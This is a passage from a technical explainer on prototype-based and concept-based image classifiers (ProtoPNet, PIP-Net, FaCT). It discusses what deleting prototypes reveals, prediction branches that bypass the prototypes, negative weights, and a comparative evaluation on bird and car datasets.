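The guarantee applies to every input with the same listed scores, but another photograph will almost never match all 314 exactly. In practice, the list shows only that the remaining scores could not have changed this particular prediction. The guarantee also doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so the list would be just as valid if part of the head's score of 4 came from the wing.

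### What deleting a prototype shows

Deleting prototypes from ProtoPNet simply takes their weighted scores out of the logits, but the effect on the predicted species is harder to interpret.

Suppose clay-coloured sparrow has two almost identical head prototypes that contribute 3.9 each, while the logit for Brewer's sparrow is 3. Deleting either prototype leaves clay-coloured sparrow ahead by 0.9, but deleting both puts Brewer's sparrow ahead by 3. A researcher who deleted one prototype at a time and recorded only the predicted species would conclude that neither mattered.

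Duplicates like these are common. Elhadri and colleagues note that early networks, which gave every class a fixed number of prototypes, learned many redundant ones. ProtoPNet's cluster cost does little to prevent this because it counts only the best match in each photograph.

Readjusting the output weights after a deletion can hide even the effect on the logit. In the example, readjustment could set the remaining head prototype's weight to 2, which would restore the full logit of 7.8. The experiment would then show that the network can produce the same logit without the deleted vector, although that vector had supplied half of the original. To find out what the original network used, the experimenter has to keep the other weights fixed.

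The result also depends on what replaces the deleted score. Setting it to zero corresponds to an infinitely distant match, which no photograph produces. If the head prototype scores 1.4 on an average bird, only 2.5 of its 3.9 points reflect anything special about this one, and replacing the score with its average would measure that smaller amount.

Deleting prototypes can repair a classifier as well as test it. When researchers trained PIP-Net on photographs of skin lesions, some of its prototypes responded to coloured patches on the skin that appeared only beside benign lesions. Le and colleagues describe how setting the output weights of such prototypes to zero removes them from the decision. The repair is complete only if it covers every prototype that responds to the patches, because any that remain can still let the patches affect the prediction.

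### Predictions that bypass the prototypes

So far, the logit has come entirely from prototypes. Le and colleagues point out that some models have a second branch, such as an ordinary classifier for the whole image, that also feeds the prediction. If the model adds the two branches, the logit is

$$v_k = v_k^{\text{prototypes}} + v_k^{\text{other}}$$

Suppose the prototypes give clay-coloured sparrow 2 points and Brewer's sparrow 3, while the other branch gives them 4 and 1. The model predicts clay-coloured sparrow by 6 to 4, even though its prototypes favour Brewer's. A display of matching clay-coloured heads would accurately describe the prototype branch but give the wrong reason for the prediction.

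Switching off one branch can show whether the prediction depends on it, but the result can be misleading if the branches are redundant. If both branches favour clay-coloured sparrow by 3 points, the model still predicts that species when either one is switched off. An experimenter should therefore switch off each branch in turn and record the change in the logits as well as the predicted species. Training a new model without prototypes does not show how much the original model relies on them, because the other branch can learn to compensate for their absence.

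Some designs use prototypes only during training and discard them before making predictions. The prototypes may have shaped the features, but the model computes no prototype scores when it classifies a photograph.

### Negative weights, pruning and a comparison on 22 measures

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net under the same conditions in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. They built all three on a ResNet-50 and trained each four times on different parts of the training data. They also tested ProtoPNet after pruning, which deletes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species. The datasets were the birds, the cars, a set of animal photographs whose backgrounds differ between training and testing, and a set for which the network predicts visible attributes of animals instead of a single class.

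In these results for birds, a prototype counts as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score in the photograph.

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active per photograph | Negative weights for each positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 | 0.19 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 0.54 |
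| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 0 |

Two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes are active in a typical photograph, and a user sees perhaps ten. However, this count does not take the output weights into account. Most of the 1,348 active prototypes belong to species that are not close competitors, and have little or no weight for the species that are. The threshold for counting a prototype as active is also low. If the best match scores 4, a prototype is active when a latent patch lies within a squared distance of 2 from it.

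ProtoPNet's output weights can be negative, as the last column shows. They are commonly described as only positive, including by Elhadri and colleagues, but the original training procedure only pushes the weights to other species towards zero. In the runs by Schlinge and colleagues, about 0.7% of the 400,000 weights, or about 2,800, were not zero, and roughly 560 of those would be negative. This happened even though they started the weights to other species at 0 instead of the original −0.5. For the animal attributes, ProtoPNet had almost as many negative weights as positive ones.

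When a prototype has a negative weight for a class, the absence of a match counts as evidence for that class. Suppose a Brewer's head prototype has a weight of −0.5 for clay-coloured sparrow. A bird that scores 3 on the prototype loses 1.5 points for clay-coloured sparrow, while a bird that scores 1 loses only 0.5, so the second bird gains a point over the first by looking less like a Brewer's sparrow. A display of matching clay-coloured patches cannot show this. The column counts weights regardless of their size, so it doesn't show how often they change a prediction.

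Pruning lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on birds and cars. Schlinge and colleagues take this as a sign that prototypes which match no single class, presumably those for background, still contribute significantly to classification. That may be true, but ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds varied between runs by 1.3 points before pruning and 1.8 points after, and pruning slightly raised accuracy on the animal photographs. There is stronger evidence that pruning did not work as intended. It removed only about 5% of the bird prototypes, and the remaining ones overlapped the background about as much as before.

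The comparison used 22 measures of explanation quality, 13 of them new. The measures cover how much scores change with noise outside the highlighted region or slight changes to the whole picture, how different the prototypes are from each other, and whether each prototype stays on the object and on one body part. PIP-Net did best overall. Its prototypes were the most stable and the most distinct, while those of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool lay close together in the latent space. None of the networks had prototypes that consistently matched one body part.

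Schlinge and colleagues computed the measures of prototype quality from the five most active prototypes in each photograph, because those are what a user would see. The results therefore provide little information about the other prototypes, which can also affect the prediction. None of the 22 measures involves deleting a prototype to see whether the prediction changes.

The networks were also less accurate than their published versions. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were 5 to 10 percentage points lower on birds and cars, and PIP-Net was about 8 points lower. Schlinge and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's loss mainly to its feature map, which they reduced from the original 28 by 28 to 7 by 7 so that all the networks would be comparable.

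Elhadri and colleagues found no agreement in the field on how to judge such explanations. Of the 53 papers in their survey, 45 present methods and only three are analyses. Most evaluations rely on automatic measures, which Elhadri and colleagues consider too simple for comparing the prototypes of two different models. Tests with experts on real tasks are rare because they are expensive, and few datasets mark the parts of objects.

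The survey also reports that training the same design again can produce quite different prototypes. Each network's explanation may still be faithful to its own computation, but a user who sees one network's prototypes can't assume that another network trained on the same photographs would rely on the same cases.

### When the contributions add up exactly

A display could avoid missing terms by accounting for the whole logit. ProtoPNet's full scoring sheet already does this, and *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to concepts that a network detects in its earlier layers. FaCT rewrites each latent patch as a combination of learned vectors, called concepts. Between 8 and 32 concepts can be active at a location, out of a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. The remaining layers receive only the rewritten patches, so anything the concepts fail to capture cannot affect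 the logit.

Those layers are of a special kind called B-cos, which add no constant terms. For any one photograph, they act together like a single set of weights. If $U_{ijk}$ is the strength of concept $k$ at location $(i,j)$, the logit for class $c$ is

$$v_c = \sum_k \underbrace{\sum_{i,j} \tilde w^{\,c}_{ijk}(U)\;U_{ijk}}_{\text{contribution of concept } k}$$

The same property allows each concept's strength to be divided exactly among the pixels. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". On ImageNet, adding concepts to the B-cos networks lowered their accuracy by less than three percentage points.

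The weights $\tilde w$ depend on the concepts themselves, so a concept's contribution can differ from the change in output when that concept is deleted. For example, a single B-cos unit multiplies the dot product of its weights and inputs by the cosine of the angle between them. With weights (1, 0) and two concepts of strength 3 and 4, the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. The exact division assigns 1.8 to the first concept and 0 to the second. But deleting the second concept raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so its presence lowers the output by 1.2 even though its contribution is 0. This cannot happen in ProtoPNet's last layer, where the weights are fixed.

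Contributions that add up exactly therefore still need testing. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their contributions and found that the logit and accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by other measures of importance. So the contributions predict the effect of deletion fairly well, despite what can happen in a single unit.

At one of the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after the researchers deleted only a few concepts, which turned out to contribute to every decision the network made. When they protected these concepts from deletion, ranking concepts by contribution still outperformed the alternatives. Such a concept may be essential to the network, but if it raises all the logits equally, it doesn't explain why the network chose one class over another.

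The difference between two logits is more informative. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examine a photograph of basketball that their network classified as volleyball. Four concepts, which they describe as a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt and limbs, contributed to both the volleyball and basketball logits. Two others each contributed to only one. If the descriptions are right, the four shared concepts show what the network treated as common to the two sports.

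The sum of the contributions does not show whether the concepts are described correctly. People work out what a concept stands for by looking at the pictures that activate it most, with the responsible pixels highlighted. In one study, 38 volunteers found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the ordinary channels of a B-cos network. This shows that people could find a meaning in the pictures, but not that the network responded to that meaning. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also used a program that labels concepts with English words. It assigned "balls" and "jerseys" to two of the concepts in the basketball photograph and "flexible" to the one they had described as limbs, but that concept's contribution is the same number under either name.

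Several designs in the literature have logits that are exact sums, but their terms refer to different things:

| Design | One term of the logit | Pictures shown beside it |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Fixed weight times similarity to a copied training patch | The source image |
| Post-hoc prototypes of Tan and colleagues | Latent patches times one part of the class weights | Training patches found by a search |
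| IsoPartFormer | Match between isolated parts and a learned prototype | Training parts found by a search |
| FaCT | Concept strength times a weight that depends on the photograph | Test images with the strongest activation |

Because FaCT's concepts are part of the network, it does not require a choice between ways of splitting a finished classifier, unlike the method of Tan and colleagues. But the concepts are not cases, and the pictures that illustrate them come from the test set. Those pictures were not used to train the network, and deleting them would change neither the concepts nor the logit.
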